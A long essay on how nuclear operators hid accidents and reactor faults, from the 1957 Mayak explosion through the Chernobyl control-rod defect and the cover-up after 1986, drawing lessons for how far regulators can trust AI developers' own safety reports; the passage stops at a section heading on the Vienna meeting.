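# Nuclear operators that hid accidents and defects, and what this means for trusting AI developers' safety reports

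## How nuclear safety depends on what operators report

A nuclear power plant makes electricity from the heat released by splitting uranium atoms in a chain reaction. The fuel keeps giving off heat after the chain reaction stops, so the plant must keep cooling it. If the cooling fails or the chain reaction runs out of control, the fuel can melt or burst and release radioactive material over a wide area. The best known of the few serious accidents are the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the explosion at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986 and the meltdowns at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011.

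The company or state body that runs a plant, called the operator, is primarily responsible for preventing such accidents. A regulator, the public authority that licenses and inspects plants, checks the operator's work. The regulator relies largely on what the operator reports, including test results, repair records, notices of faults, and calculations of what the plant can withstand.

Operators have strong reasons to want safe plants. A serious accident destroys an asset worth billions, can ruin its owner, and turns the public against nuclear power even in distant countries. Yet operators in the Soviet Union, Japan, Britain, the United States and South Korea have hidden accidents, cracks and unfavourable measurements from regulators, other operators and people living nearby. An interest in safety does not guarantee honest reports about it, partly because few people can see a plant's condition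 for themselves.

### Who knows what about a plant

Most knowledge of a plant starts with the people who run and maintain it. Control room staff are the first to see alarms and odd readings, which they record in the logbook. During refuelling shutdowns, maintenance contractors see the insides of pipes and vessels that nobody else looks at for a year or more. Designers know the assumptions behind the safety calculations, such as how the reactor behaves at very low power, and they often work for a different company or ministry. Head office receives summaries of all this, along with an estimate of what a repair or a longer shutdown would cost. The regulator receives what the rules require the operator to send, and its own inspectors add what they notice. The public sees what the operator and the regulator choose or are required to publish.

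At each handover, somebody decides what to pass on. They usually have good reasons for leaving things out, since no executive could read every logbook, but bad news can also fail to reach managers. *Changing Business as Usual* (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, 2011) cites an example from the offshore oil industry, a survey conducted in March 2010, weeks before the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico. The survey found that 46 percent of crew members felt that some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations.

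Inspectors reduce the regulator's dependence on operators' reports but don't eliminate it. The US regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), has stationed its own inspectors at every plant since 1977. Each plant has at least two of these resident inspectors, who visit the control room, review logbook entries and watch staff at work. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Oversight of Nuclear Power Plants* (2020), specialists from outside the plant add 10 to 25 routine inspections a year. Both groups check only a sample of activities, chosen by risk and past experience, because, as the NRC once put it, "it would be impossible to review every aspect of licensee performance". Between inspections, the regulator follows performance indicators that the plants calculate themselves and submit every three months. Plant staff also write the logbooks that inspectors review.

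The share of plant work that NRC inspectors examine can only be estimated. In 2012 the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group that has long criticised the NRC, put it at perhaps one task in 20. Inspectors had made 846 findings in the least serious graded category in 2011, and the group calculated that examining all the work might have produced 16,074 more. That figure assumes that the unexamined work was as faulty as the examined work, which is doubtful because inspectors aim for the riskiest activities. But even a rough estimate of one task in 20 implies that, for most of what happens in a plant, the regulator has either only the operator's word or no information at all.

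### What counts as concealment

Concealment means knowingly keeping a safety problem from someone entitled to know about it. Ignorance and honest error are more common, and neither is done knowingly. An operator is ignorant of a crack if its instruments are too coarse to detect it or nobody thought to look there. An engineer who finds the crack but misjudges its depth and reports the wrong figure has made an honest error. Both failings can be as dangerous as a lie, and an outsider who sees only the faulty report may not be able to tell whether it resulted from ignorance, error or concealment.

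Some cases fall in between. A manager who cancels an inspection for fear of what it will find does not yet know of a defect, but is hiding a reason to suspect one. A site manager may also hide a fault from head office, which then assures the regulator that there is no problem. In that case, the site manager concealed the fault, while the executives who signed the assurance were only mistaken.

"Entitled" also needs care, because it should cover more than legal rights. A licence may oblige the operator to report a fault, which gives the regulator a legal claim to the information. But staff at another plant with the same faulty part also have a claim to it, as do families living downwind. Soviet law forbade officials to disclose much of what people near Soviet reactors needed to know, so a purely legal test would wrongly find little concealment there.

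Concealment takes four forms. The simplest is silence. Managers at South Korea's Kori plant waited about a month before telling the regulator that a reactor had lost its power supply for 12 minutes in February 2012. The second is a secrecy order, in which an authority forbids other people to speak. The Soviet health ministry did this in June 1986 when it classified data on radiation injuries among Chernobyl clean-up workers. The third is false records. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), Japan's largest electricity company, left cracks out of its reactors' inspection records for years, until the practice came to light in 2002. The fourth is selected data, where the individual numbers may be genuine but the selection is rigged. In a case exposed in 2026, Chubu Electric Power picked a favourable earthquake simulation for its Hamaoka plant while telling the regulator that it had followed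 a neutral rule.

In practice these forms overlap, because an operator that stays silent about an event often has to falsify a log eventually. An inspector who has access and a reason to look can check a false record against the machine. Selected data are harder to catch, because every figure submitted may pass a check, and the evidence of wrongdoing is in the figures the operator left out.

### The shared-interest argument

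There is a serious argument that operators can be expected to report honestly without much compulsion. Its best-known statement is *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's study of the American nuclear industry after Three Mile Island, which draws on well over one hundred interviews. Operators are hostages of each other because most people cannot tell a well-run plant from a badly run one, so an accident at the worst plant damages the reputation of all the others, even though their operators have no control over how it is run.

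Major nuclear accidents have hurt the whole industry. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), by Cristian Trout, an employee of a company that insures AI risks, reviews what followed them. After Three Mile Island, a public and regulatory backlash cut the American industry's profits and slowed its growth. After Fukushima, nearly all of Japan's reactors stood idle for several years, including those of companies that had no part in the accident, and opposition to nuclear power grew as far away as Germany and Switzerland. Operators drew the same conclusion. After Chernobyl, they founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 1989, and its members now run more than 460 reactors. WANO gives as its founding lesson that "an event at one plant impacted every plant".

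An operator has a selfish reason to care about a cracked pipe in someone else's reactor, because the same pipe may be cracking in its own and an accident at either would cost it money. It can expect to hear about such cracks only if it tells others about its own. *Building on the past*, an interview with WANO in Nuclear Engineering International, argues that because operators face a common danger, each has a duty to share its operating experience.

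Operators are also well qualified to criticise one another. They employ people who have run the same equipment, whereas a government agency struggles to match industry salaries. The Deepwater Horizon commission thought it illusory to expect public regulators of offshore drilling ever to equal the companies' expertise. Nuclear operators lose little commercially by being candid with each other. American operators created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979 to inspect one another. In *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (2015), James Ellis, a former head of INPO, explained that this arrangement had worked in the United States because electricity companies served separate regions and competed little, ran essentially identical technology, and had no trade secrets to protect from each other.

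Trout raises the obvious objection that an industry's good reputation benefits careless companies as much as careful ones, so each company is tempted to save on safety and rely on the others' efforts. Defenders of the argument can answer that it doesn't depend on goodwill, because the industry also rewarded and penalized companies individually. As the Deepwater Horizon commission described the system in 2011, INPO graded every American plant and its president read out the grades to the assembled chief executives. An executive with a poor grade had to explain it to the others on the spot. The industry's mutual insurer also charged lower premiums to plants with top grades.

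Two difficulties remain, and I think neither is minor.

The shared danger existed long before operators acted on it. Before Three Mile Island, each American nuclear company behaved like an "island unto itself", according to Rees, whom the commission quotes. Operators founded WANO only after Chernobyl. "It is sad that we have needed accidents to persuade us," its first chairman, Lord Marshall, told the founding meeting in Moscow, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Global Nuclear Safety Group Forms* (1989). A shared interest in safety does not make operators more open if they overlook or discount it.

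The argument also gives operators a much stronger reason to be candid with each other than with everyone else. If bad news about one plant hurts all operators, they share an interest in keeping it from the public. Trout, relying on a 1983 Washington Post article, gives an example from the aftermath of Three Mile Island. The plant's owner sued the reactor's manufacturer, and damaging facts about both companies began to come out in court. Other nuclear plant owners pressed for a settlement, and the case ended abruptly.

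### Peer review and safeguards

Peer review, in which staff from other operators confidentially assess a plant, relies on the shared-interest argument, whereas the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) do not. An INPO team of about 20 people, some on loan from other operators, spends two weeks at a plant. It shares the results only with the company's chief executive and site managers, though it alerts the NRC to serious problems. WANO's reviews are also strictly confidential. *Two decades of WANO* (World Nuclear News) reports that WANO considers this essential to an open and honest exchange. Peer reviewers count on the host wanting to learn about its own weak points. Safeguards inspectors can't, because they are checking whether a state is diverting nuclear material to weapons, and a state that is doing so will lie. Safeguards also begin with a self-report, in which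 the state declares what material it holds, but inspectors test that declaration by measuring samples, sealing containers, installing cameras and looking for discrepancies. These checks do not test safety, so an inspector could account for all the uranium in a plant without learning that its pipes are cracked.

### Why the question has returned with AI

People who design institutions for AI now face a similar choice. The companies that build the most capable AI models hold most of the information about how those models behave in tests and what has gone wrong with them. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that they often discuss the IAEA as a model. Several recent proposals, however, resemble WANO more closely.

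*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes that AI companies disclose incidents and near-misses to one another so that all can learn faster from failures. It points to a 2025 joint exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own tests on the other's public models. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls for a dedicated organisation through which developers could share incidents, with technical methods to keep sensitive details private. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) favours sharing information "even among competitors where needed", but also asks for stronger incentives and accountability. All these proposals depend on the quality of developers' reports.

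Some proposals blend the two nuclear models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would have government AI safety institutes in different countries test models together, and holds that this "will be in AI companies' interests too". It then compares the institutes' work to "IAEA safeguards for assessing nuclear safety", but safeguards check that nuclear material isn't diverted to weapons. An institute that relies on a company's interest in safety can accept the models and documents it is offered, while one modelled on safeguards would need a way to find what the company had held back.

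Trout applies Rees's argument to AI and expects a disaster at one developer to damage the whole industry. But Trout also expects fierce competition to tempt each developer to cut corners. Participants in a 2026 workshop were also wary, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which records their discussions.

 

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that developers have strong commercial and geopolitical incentives to play down the risks of their systems. Its participants wanted companies to be able to report to a trusted third party outside both government and industry. Their model was NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which they described as a response to companies' reluctance to share data directly with regulators. Such an intermediary can make it less risky for a developer to admit problems, but the developer still decides what to report.

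## Soviet accidents and design faults kept secret before 1986

The Soviet Ministry of Medium Machine-Building, whose name was a cover, made nuclear weapons and was responsible for the design of the country's largest power reactors. Until 1984 it also included the committee that supervised reactor safety. Its officials had learned secrecy in weapons work and followed the same rules when they began to generate electricity.

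### The waste-tank explosion at Mayak, 1957

On 29 September 1957 an underground tank of radioactive waste exploded at Mayak, a plant in the southern Urals that made plutonium for bombs. The accident is usually called Kyshtym, after a nearby town. Mayak's workers lived in a closed city, Cheliabinsk-40. According to Brown's *The Kyshtym Explosion*, they received higher wages and better housing than other people but had to pass political vetting and sign oaths of secrecy. The blast scattered radioactive particles over about 400 square miles, and the authorities moved 10,000 people out. Thirty villages disappeared from Soviet maps, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviets Acknowledge 1957 Accident*. The government said nothing about the accident in public for almost 32 years.

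Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet biologist living in exile in London, brought the accident to wide attention in the West almost in passing, in *Two decades of dissidence* (1976), a New Scientist article about Soviet scientists' quarrels with their government. He wrote that buried nuclear waste in the Urals had overheated and erupted like a volcano, that tens of thousands of people were affected and hundreds died, and that many places were told to evacuate only after people showed symptoms of radiation sickness. He was right that stored waste had exploded and contaminated a large area, but he gave the wrong year, placed the explosion near the wrong town, and described a burial ground rather than a tank.

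Medvedev did not know the accident would be news to Western experts, according to Patterson (1979), a writer on nuclear power who reviewed his later book about it. Within days Sir John Hill, chairman of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, dismissed the story as "rubbish" and "a figment of the imagination".

Medvedev set out to prove it from published Soviet science. In 1958 a former professor had offered him a post at a secret institute that studied the contaminated region. He turned it down because of the censorship, but he knew which colleagues had taken jobs there. Their names disappeared from the journals until the late 1960s, when the censors began to let them publish if they disguised their fieldwork as experiments in unnamed places. Medvedev showed that the lakes and forests in their papers held far more strontium-90 than any responsible scientist would release on purpose. In one supposed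 experiment, the radiation killed whole stands of mature trees, and the damage was worse on the windward side. Soviet scientists had presented some of this work at a conference in Geneva in 1971, in a session chaired by Sir John Hill, and nobody asked any questions about it.

The disbelief lasted several years. Harold Agnew, director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, and the physicist Edward Teller discounted Medvedev's findings and asked for concrete evidence. Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee also disputed some of his deductions, but they took seriously a second witness, the émigré scientist Lev Tumerman, who had driven through the area in 1961. Trabalka, Eyman and Auerbach recounted in *Analysis of the 1957-58 Soviet Nuclear Accident* (1979) that Tumerman came across a highly radioactive restricted zone 20 to 30 km long. Trabalka and colleagues (1980) then reported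 in *Science* that the Soviet papers appeared to confirm an extensive contaminated zone.

American intelligence had heard of the accident long before. The Black Vault, an archive of declassified documents, cites a CIA report of May 1958 that drew on Soviet employees and visitors at the Brussels world fair. The agency released a set of such reports in November 1977 after a freedom of information request, and critics immediately accused it of having withheld them, according to the news story *C.I.A. accused of hiding news of Soviet N-disaster*. *The Kyshtym Nuclear Accident* (CIA, 1978), a secret memo to the agency's director, advised against releasing an unclassified account. The memo accepted that there had been an accident but said Medvedev had greatly exaggerated it. It also cited the intense American debate over nuclear safety and waste, in which the agency might "get caught in the middle".

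The Soviet government admitted the explosion in June 1989. Until then, its secrecy had protected the weapons programme but harmed people who lived on contaminated land without knowing why it was dangerous. By staying silent, the CIA avoided a domestic dispute. Hill seems to have made an honest error, since there is no sign he knew the story was true. The secrecy also hindered technical understanding. In 1978, 21 years after the explosion, the CIA memo still called such an event in a waste store "scientifically incredible".

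### Fuel damage at Leningrad, 1975

According to a paper released by the NRC, Soviet power officials told American visitors in the late 1970s that they knew nothing of an accident in the Urals and that the country's civilian plants had never been involved in anything of the kind. By then, an accident at the first of the large RBMK power reactors had damaged its fuel and released radioactivity. The officials may not have known the details, because the weapons ministry ran the reactor's plant and shut other ministries out of the investigation.

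In an RBMK, graphite blocks slow the neutrons that sustain the chain reaction, and water boiling in some 1,700 separate tubes removes the heat. Leningrad unit 1, which started in 1973 about 70 km from the city, was partly used to test the design. *The Leningrad nuclear power plant Accident (1975)* (Yusov, Sheretyuk and Karpukhina, 2024) cites a shift supervisor's count of 2,500 technical decisions that changed the original plans during construction and commissioning. Its account of the accident rests mostly on memoirs, including those of Vitaly Abakumov, an engineer on shift that night.

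Early on 30 November 1975, the crew was taking one of the reactor's two turbines out of service for repair. An engineer disconnected the wrong generator, which was still carrying a full load, and the safety systems shut down first the turbine and then the reactor. After a shutdown, xenon builds up in the fuel and absorbs neutrons, which makes it very hard to return to full power for a day or two. The crew could wait or pull out control rods to overcome the xenon. They pulled out nearly all the rods, which broke the operating rules. According to Abakumov, the plant's chief engineer had taught staff to put the electricity plan first, and the crew was afraid of losing its bonus.

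The chain reaction restarted in only one part of the core, where the fuel overheated, its metal casing failed, and a tube burst and leaked into the graphite. Staff later unloaded nearly a hundred leaking fuel assemblies. Estimates of the release range from 137,000 to 1.5 million curies, and nobody warned the people living nearby.

The ministry then investigated its own accident. A commission that met in May 1976 found a fundamental problem with the reactor. Water absorbs some neutrons, so when it turns to steam, more neutrons are left to split uranium. In an RBMK this could raise the power, which made more steam and raised the power again. According to the Chernobyl plant's own *Reasons and scale of the accident*, the commission concluded that the reactor could not stop the chain reaction fast enough to counter this effect. The Kurchatov Institute, the reactor's scientific manager, wanted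 an additional, faster shutdown system. The commission asked it and the institute that had designed the reactor for further calculations and recommendations.

*The Chernobyl Accident* (IAEA, 1992), a review by the agency's nuclear safety advisers, reprints the findings of a later Soviet commission, headed by N. A. Shteynberg, on what became of this advice. The plants received a faster shutdown system only after 1986. The ministry did make smaller changes, such as using richer fuel and improving the automatic control of power in each part of the core. It also required operators to keep absorbing material equivalent to at least 15 control rods in the core. Chernobyl's operators worked under this rule, but nobody told them how important it was.

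The official explanation attributed the Leningrad accident to a manufacturing defect in the burst tube rather than to the reactor's design. The Ministry of Power was preparing to run RBMKs at Kursk and Chernobyl, but the investigators refused to let its staff take part in the investigation or even read the findings. One of the ministry's staff, Vitaly Borets, was a trainee from Chernobyl who was at Leningrad at the time. The day after the accident, he asked in the control room to read the shift log, but the plant's director had forbidden staff to share such information with anyone from the ministry.

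The weapons ministry, its institutes and the crew at Leningrad knew about the accident, but residents and the staff of every other plant that was about to run the same reactor did not. Blaming the tube meant that the design institute did not have to admit its reactor had a dangerous flaw. It also protected the construction plan, under which RBMKs were to supply 8 of the 11.9 gigawatts of nuclear capacity planned for 1966 to 1977. On 1 December 1975, the day after the accident, the Soviet government approved the technical design of Chernobyl's units 3 and 4.

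### Fuel damage at Chernobyl, 1982

In September 1982, fuel failed in the unit 1 reactor at Chernobyl. The IAEA's advisers regard this accident and the one at Leningrad as signs of major weaknesses in the RBMK and in how it was run. They found that the two accidents together led to very limited changes at most.

The plant now lists the 1982 accident among those that the Soviet authorities concealed, and it attributes the secrecy to political prestige. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, leaders of the Soviet nuclear industry had announced that one like it was "impossible under socialism". Admitting in 1982 that fuel had been damaged at a showpiece plant would have embarrassed them and raised questions about unit 4, which was due to start up in December 1983.

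It is less clear who did not know about the accidents. Anatoly Dyatlov, Chernobyl's deputy chief engineer, later testified that he had not known of earlier accidents at reactors of the same type. This is plausible for the Leningrad accident, but it would have been hard for him not to know about the 1982 accident in another unit of his own plant. That accident was kept secret from the public and probably from other plants. At Chernobyl itself, the greater failure seems to have been that nobody studied what it implied for the reactor's design.

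### How a control rod could speed up the reactor

About a year later, engineers measured a fault in the control rods, which were supposed to stop the reactor. Power could rise briefly when the rods began to enter the core, which is called the rod-tip effect.

A control rod contains an absorber, which soaks up neutrons and slows the chain reaction. Operators raise rods out of the core to increase power and lower them to reduce it. In the RBMK, each rod moved in its own water-filled channel. If water filled the space left by a raised rod, it would absorb some neutrons too, and raising the rod would increase power less. The designers therefore hung a length of graphite, called a displacer, beneath the absorber of most rods. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so moving a rod with a displacer had a stronger effect.

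But the graphite displacer was shorter than the 7-metre core. When a rod was fully raised, the displacer sat in the middle of the core, with 1.25 metres of water above and below it. In an emergency shutdown the whole assembly moved down, and the graphite pushed the water out of the bottom of the channel. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the chain reaction there sped up while the absorber was only starting to enter the core at the top. The rods travelled at about 0.4 metres per second, so the graphite took roughly three seconds to fill the lower gap. Complete insertion took 18 seconds.

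This would hardly matter with a single rod, but it was dangerous with many. The core was almost 12 metres across, so large that distant parts of it behaved almost like separate reactors, and the absorbers at the top could not reliably restrain a surge at the bottom. The surge was also larger when more rods were fully raised at the start of the shutdown, because a rod that was already partly inserted had little or no water left beneath its graphite, and its absorber could start to work at once.

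Calculations made after 1986 show that the effect of an emergency shutdown depended heavily on the number of rods in the core. With the equivalent of about 30 rods, a shutdown damped the reaction strongly. With about 15, it had only a weak effect during the first six seconds. With seven, it sped the reaction up for the first eight seconds. The extra heat then boiled more water, and the steam effect that the Leningrad commission had described increased the power further.

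Early RBMK designs had control rods long enough to cover the full height of the core. In the final version, the designers shortened the rods' absorbers to 5 metres and cut the number of rods reserved for emergencies from 68 to between 21 and 24.

### Who knew about the rod-tip effect

Engineers measured the effect in November and December 1983, during start-up tests at Ignalina 1 in Lithuania and at Chernobyl 4, the reactor that exploded on 26 April 1986. On 23 December the Kurchatov Institute warned in a letter that an emergency shutdown at reduced power could increase the reaction, and that closer analysis would probably reveal "other dangerous situations". It wanted new rods with no water column beneath them, and a new study of how the reactor would behave in accidents. In the meantime, it proposed limiting how many rods operators could raise fully.

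On 2 February 1984, the design institute told the other organisations involved and every RBMK plant that it intended to allow no more than 150 rods to be fully raised, out of 211 in the newer reactors. The rest would have to be at least half a metre into the core. This limit would have been a poor safeguard. The Shteynberg commission calculated that operators could have obeyed it with only three to five rods' worth of absorber in the core, when the existing rules already required 15.

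The limit never entered the operating procedures, and nobody replaced the rods. The IAEA's advisers found that the matter had apparently been forgotten, and that many people believed the dangerous conditions would never arise. The designers may have known of the problem for much longer. In February 1977 the chief design engineer proposed that an emergency signal should also push short rods up into the core from below. The Shteynberg commission describes this as a remedy for the same effect, but most RBMKs, including Chernobyl 4, never received this feature.

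Soviet engineers were capable of devising remedies. Within six weeks of the explosion, the authorities announced that operators must keep nearly all control rods inserted at least 1.2 metres into the core and maintain the equivalent of 30 rods in the core instead of 15.

The managers of all RBMK plants knew about the 1983 measurements, according to the Chernobyl plant, but the operators did not. Their procedures treated the 15-rod minimum as a way to keep power evenly spread, and the operators had no reason to think the emergency button depended on it. They also could not easily check whether the reactor met the minimum, because the equipment that calculated the figure was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a result.

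It is hard to say how much of this was concealment and how much was neglect. The plant accuses the designers of deliberately hiding the reactor's faults, but it has an obvious interest in saying so, and by its own account its managers had the information and could have passed it on. The Shteynberg commission's more plausible view is that the designers knew of the danger but never worked out how severe the consequences could be, and so did not press the matter.

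Soviet rules required designers to list every way a plant departed from the safety regulations and to get approval for each. The documents for Chernobyl's units 3 and 4 contained no such list, although the Shteynberg commission found that the control rods alone violated several articles of the regulations. The regulator approved the documents anyway. Because no violations were listed, nobody had to compensate for them, and senior designers could keep assuring everyone that the RBMK was extremely safe.

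### Whether secrecy caused the accident

In *Chernobyl*, Shlyakhter and Wilson call the accident the inevitable outcome of bad design, bad management and bad communication, and they attribute much of the failure to secrecy. They argue that people learn from mistakes, but can learn only from their own when accidents are kept secret. Their most telling example is that Dyatlov did not know about the earlier accident at the Leningrad plant.

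The 1986 Chernobyl accident resembled the 1975 accident at Leningrad. In both, the crew had a reactor full of xenon, pulled out nearly all the control rods to keep it running, and operated it at low power with a core they could barely monitor. An engineer who had read an honest account of Leningrad might well have recognised the danger at Chernobyl and stopped. The Shteynberg commission likewise thought that operators who understood the 15-rod minimum might have refused to carry on.

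The Kurchatov Institute and the design institute were best placed to correct the control rods, and they knew all about the fault. They had measurements, a list of remedies and more than two years to act, and secrecy did not stop them. They failed because they underestimated the danger and because neither was fully responsible for the safety of a running plant.

The design could also cause an accident even if the crew obeyed the rules. The Shteynberg commission described a reactor running at full power with 26 rods' worth of absorber, which the rules permitted. After a fault, its safety systems automatically reduce the power. Xenon builds up, and about an hour later the margin has fallen below 15 rods. The rules then require a shutdown, which could itself set off the same kind of surge as in 1986. Telling the operators about the rods would have made this less likely but would not have removed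 the design fault.

Secrecy and bad management were linked, however. The designers could leave a known fault in place partly because nobody outside their circle could see it and insist on a repair. The IAEA's advisers judged that independent review would surely have exposed the RBMK's defects. If the Ministry of Power had read the Leningrad findings, it would at least have had grounds to demand better rods before accepting units 3 and 4. It might still have done nothing, since it ignored repeated odd signals from its own reactors, according to one Kurchatov Institute analysis.

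Shlyakhter and Wilson go too far in calling the accident inevitable, since they themselves point out that an accident usually has several causes and that removing any of them may prevent it. The test on the night of the explosion was planned for 700 megawatts of heat, but the crew ran it at about 200. The Shteynberg commission thought the accident might not have happened at the planned power. Secrecy made the accident more likely because operators did not know what they were risking, and because the decision to repair the reactor stayed with the institutes that would have had to admit their mistake. Openness could have taken that decision away from the institutes only if someone outside them had also had the power to shut the reactors down.

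## What was hidden after the Chernobyl explosion

Soviet officials could not keep the explosion of 26 April 1986 secret for long, because the fallout reached Sweden within about two days, but they could still control much of what people learned about it. They told residents little about the radiation, and only after a delay. That August they gave foreign experts a detailed account of the accident that did not explain the fault in the control rods. Crews at the other RBMK plants received new operating rules and an official explanation that blamed the Chernobyl operators.

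### Residents and the Soviet public

The reactor exploded at 1.23 on a Saturday morning, and the first reports to Moscow were wrong. The plant's director, Viktor Bryukhanov, told a senior Communist Party official that the fire was out and the reactor undamaged. The energy ministry told the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, that crews were cooling the core and that health officials saw no need to evacuate anyone. *Top Secret Chernobyl* (National Security Archive, 2019), a collection from a Washington research institute that publishes government records, describes both messages.

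Schools and shops opened as usual that day in Pripyat, the plant workers' town. *The Chernobyl' Accident* (CIA, 1987), a research paper that the agency released in 2025, reports that health officers at the town's hospital were treating casualties and measuring radiation, but told residents who asked that there had been no accident. According to testimony at the plant managers' trial in 1987, plant officials ordered staff to keep quiet about radiation levels, and staff reported lower levels to their superiors than they had measured. The plant had no instruments outside its own site. Army chemical troops took the first comprehensive readings in the town that evening.

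On Sunday 27 April, about 36 hours after the explosion, more than 1,100 buses took some 47,000 people out of Pripyat in less than three hours. Officials gave residents under an hour's notice and no further information, because they feared causing panic.

The rest of the country still knew nothing. On the morning of Monday 28 April, radiation alarms went off at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, and staff found that the contamination came from outside. Radioactive dust had travelled about 900 miles, and Swedish experts worked out almost all of what had happened, according to Savranskaya (2020), in the second volume of *Top Secret Chernobyl*. The CIA learned of the accident from Sweden that day. At nine in the evening, after Sweden had angrily demanded information, the Soviet news agency TASS issued a brief notice. The Politburo soon knew far more than TASS had disclosed. *April 29, 1986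 Politburo Session Notes* (National Security Archive, 1986) summarises a briefing by Anatoly Aleksandrov, president of the Academy of Sciences, with the words "The biggest accident".

Kiev, a city of 2.5 million people, lies about 100 km south of the plant. From 30 April the authorities barred foreign diplomats from travelling there. The KGB, the security police, confiscated radiation instruments from institutes and laboratories in the area for about two weeks. The May Day parade went ahead. The buses that had evacuated Pripyat were decontaminated and back in Kiev in time for the holiday, and on 3 and 4 May they went out again to evacuate the town of Chernobyl, 15 km from the reactor.

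Ukraine's health minister gave the first public health warnings on 5 May, nine days after the explosion, and Belorussia's warnings came later. Poland and Finland had already begun to advise their people. On 11 May the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov admitted that a larger catastrophe had been possible until that day, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Nuclear Plant Crisis Is Over, Soviets Report*. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, first spoke publicly about the accident on 14 May.

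### The secret health records

The government's own health figures came out only as the Soviet Union collapsed. Alla Yaroshinskaya was a journalist who represented Zhytomyr, a city 86 miles from Chernobyl, in the Soviet parliament. In 1991 she gained access to the minutes of the Politburo group set up to manage the accident. That December she saw workers loading the parliament's archives into cars and decided to copy the minutes at once. Officials would not let her use the parliament's copier, so she copied them at the newspaper Izvestia. She kept one original, left a copy in its place in her safe, and published the minutes in 1992.

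The group recorded 3,454 people in hospital on 6 May, 367 of them with radiation sickness. By 12 May there were 10,198 in hospital, 345 of them with symptoms of the illness. On 8 May the group noted that the health ministry had raised the population's permitted radiation exposure tenfold, and up to fiftyfold in special cases. Yaroshinskaya believes the new limits explain why hospitals then began discharging large numbers of patients.

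Her extracts do not prove this. Many patients may have been in hospital only for examination, and governments often accept higher exposure limits in an emergency. But the people affected could not have known that the ministry had changed its definition of an acceptable dose.

Later decisions are harder to defend. On 23 June the group allowed children and pregnant women to return to 237 settlements where their calculated dose for the first year was up to 10 rem. The CIA gave 5 rem as the internationally accepted limit for the workers cleaning up the site. In August about 10,000 tons of contaminated meat was in cold stores, and another 30,000 tons was expected by the end of the year. The group's papers included advice to spread the meat as widely as possible around the country, mixing one part with ten parts of normal meat in sausages and tinned food. Dilution would have reduced the dose to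 each person, but the plan was secret, so shoppers could not choose to avoid the meat.

Yaroshinskaya's commentary is less reliable than the minutes. For example, she writes that a dose of 100 rem guarantees cancer, when it only raises the risk.

### Confusion and deception in the first days

Confusion explains much of what went wrong on the first day. Most Soviet specialists had believed that such an explosion could not happen. The plant had no plan for evacuating the town and no means of measuring radiation there. Bryukhanov may have believed his own report that the reactor was intact.

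One of the weaker excuses came from Valery Legasov, first deputy director of the Kurchatov Institute, who told American visitors that officials had delayed the evacuation because the radioactive plume lay over the likely route. This could explain a delay after the evening of 26 April, when the chemical troops began to take readings, but not why nobody told residents to stay indoors and close their windows. The trial evidence of false readings points to deception inside the plant, although prosecutors who wanted to blame the managers had reason to welcome it. If the evidence is true, officials in Moscow were partly deceived themselves before they began to conceal information.

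The silence after 27 April was deliberate. The authorities had emptied a town, so they knew the danger was serious, but they published nothing until Sweden pressed them. The KGB also confiscated instruments in Kiev, probably to stop people from measuring the radiation or sharing the results. Ivan Yemelyanov, deputy director of the institute that had designed the reactor, gave the motive in an interview with an Italian newspaper that May: "we could not cause terror in Kiev."

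Accounts conflict over who ordered the silence. In one, Gorbachev wanted to publish information quickly, but most of the Politburo overruled him. In another, he told Ukraine's party leader within an hour of the accident to say nothing. The CIA suspected that Gorbachev's supporters might have spread the first account to protect him. The available evidence does not settle which account is true.

### What the Politburo heard on 3 July

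Boris Shcherbina, a deputy prime minister, led the government commission that investigated the accident. On 3 July he presented its findings to the Politburo. The top-secret record, which the National Security Archive has translated as *Session of the Politburo of the CC CPSU* (1986), shows that he considered the operators' mistakes the main cause. But he also told the meeting that design flaws had turned those mistakes into the worst accident in the industry's history.

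Shcherbina said that the tendency of steam to increase the reactor's power had turned out to be twice as strong as the designers had projected, and that the control rods could make this worse when they began to enter the core. A group of experts had concluded that the reactor did not meet modern safety requirements and that an international inspection would lead to its being "ostracized". "RBMK reactors are potentially dangerous," Shcherbina said. He proposed finishing the six under construction and starting no more.

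In the argument that followed, Alexander Meshkov, a deputy head of the ministry responsible for the reactor's design, insisted that the reactor was safe if crews obeyed the rules. Gorbachev accused him of defending his professional pride. Legasov said that the reactor's weak spot had been known for 15 years. Shasharin, an energy ministry official, was asked whether he had known that the reactor was unreliable. He answered, "Yes but you will not find it in the papers", according to *Chernyaev's Notes from the Politburo Session About Chernobyl* (1986), taken by Anatoly Chernyaev, an aide to Gorbachev.

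Bryukhanov told the meeting that he had trusted the emergency button completely and had not known the reason for the 15-rod minimum. His account seems inconsistent with the plant's later statement that the managers of all RBMK plants knew about the 1983 rod measurements. He had good reason to claim ignorance, since the Politburo was deciding his punishment.

The energy minister, Anatoly Mayorets, pointed out that foreign specialists had already modelled the accident, and asked whether Soviet officials should "present lies to the IAEA". Gorbachev said no. He wanted to inform the agency and the world honestly about everything except specifically military matters, and called openness "a great victory for us". He also told his colleagues not to rush to publish information about the session. When the Politburo issued a public statement later that month, The Press, a New Zealand newspaper, headlined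 its report *'Gross breaches' caused accident* (1986).

### What Soviet experts told the Vienna meeting

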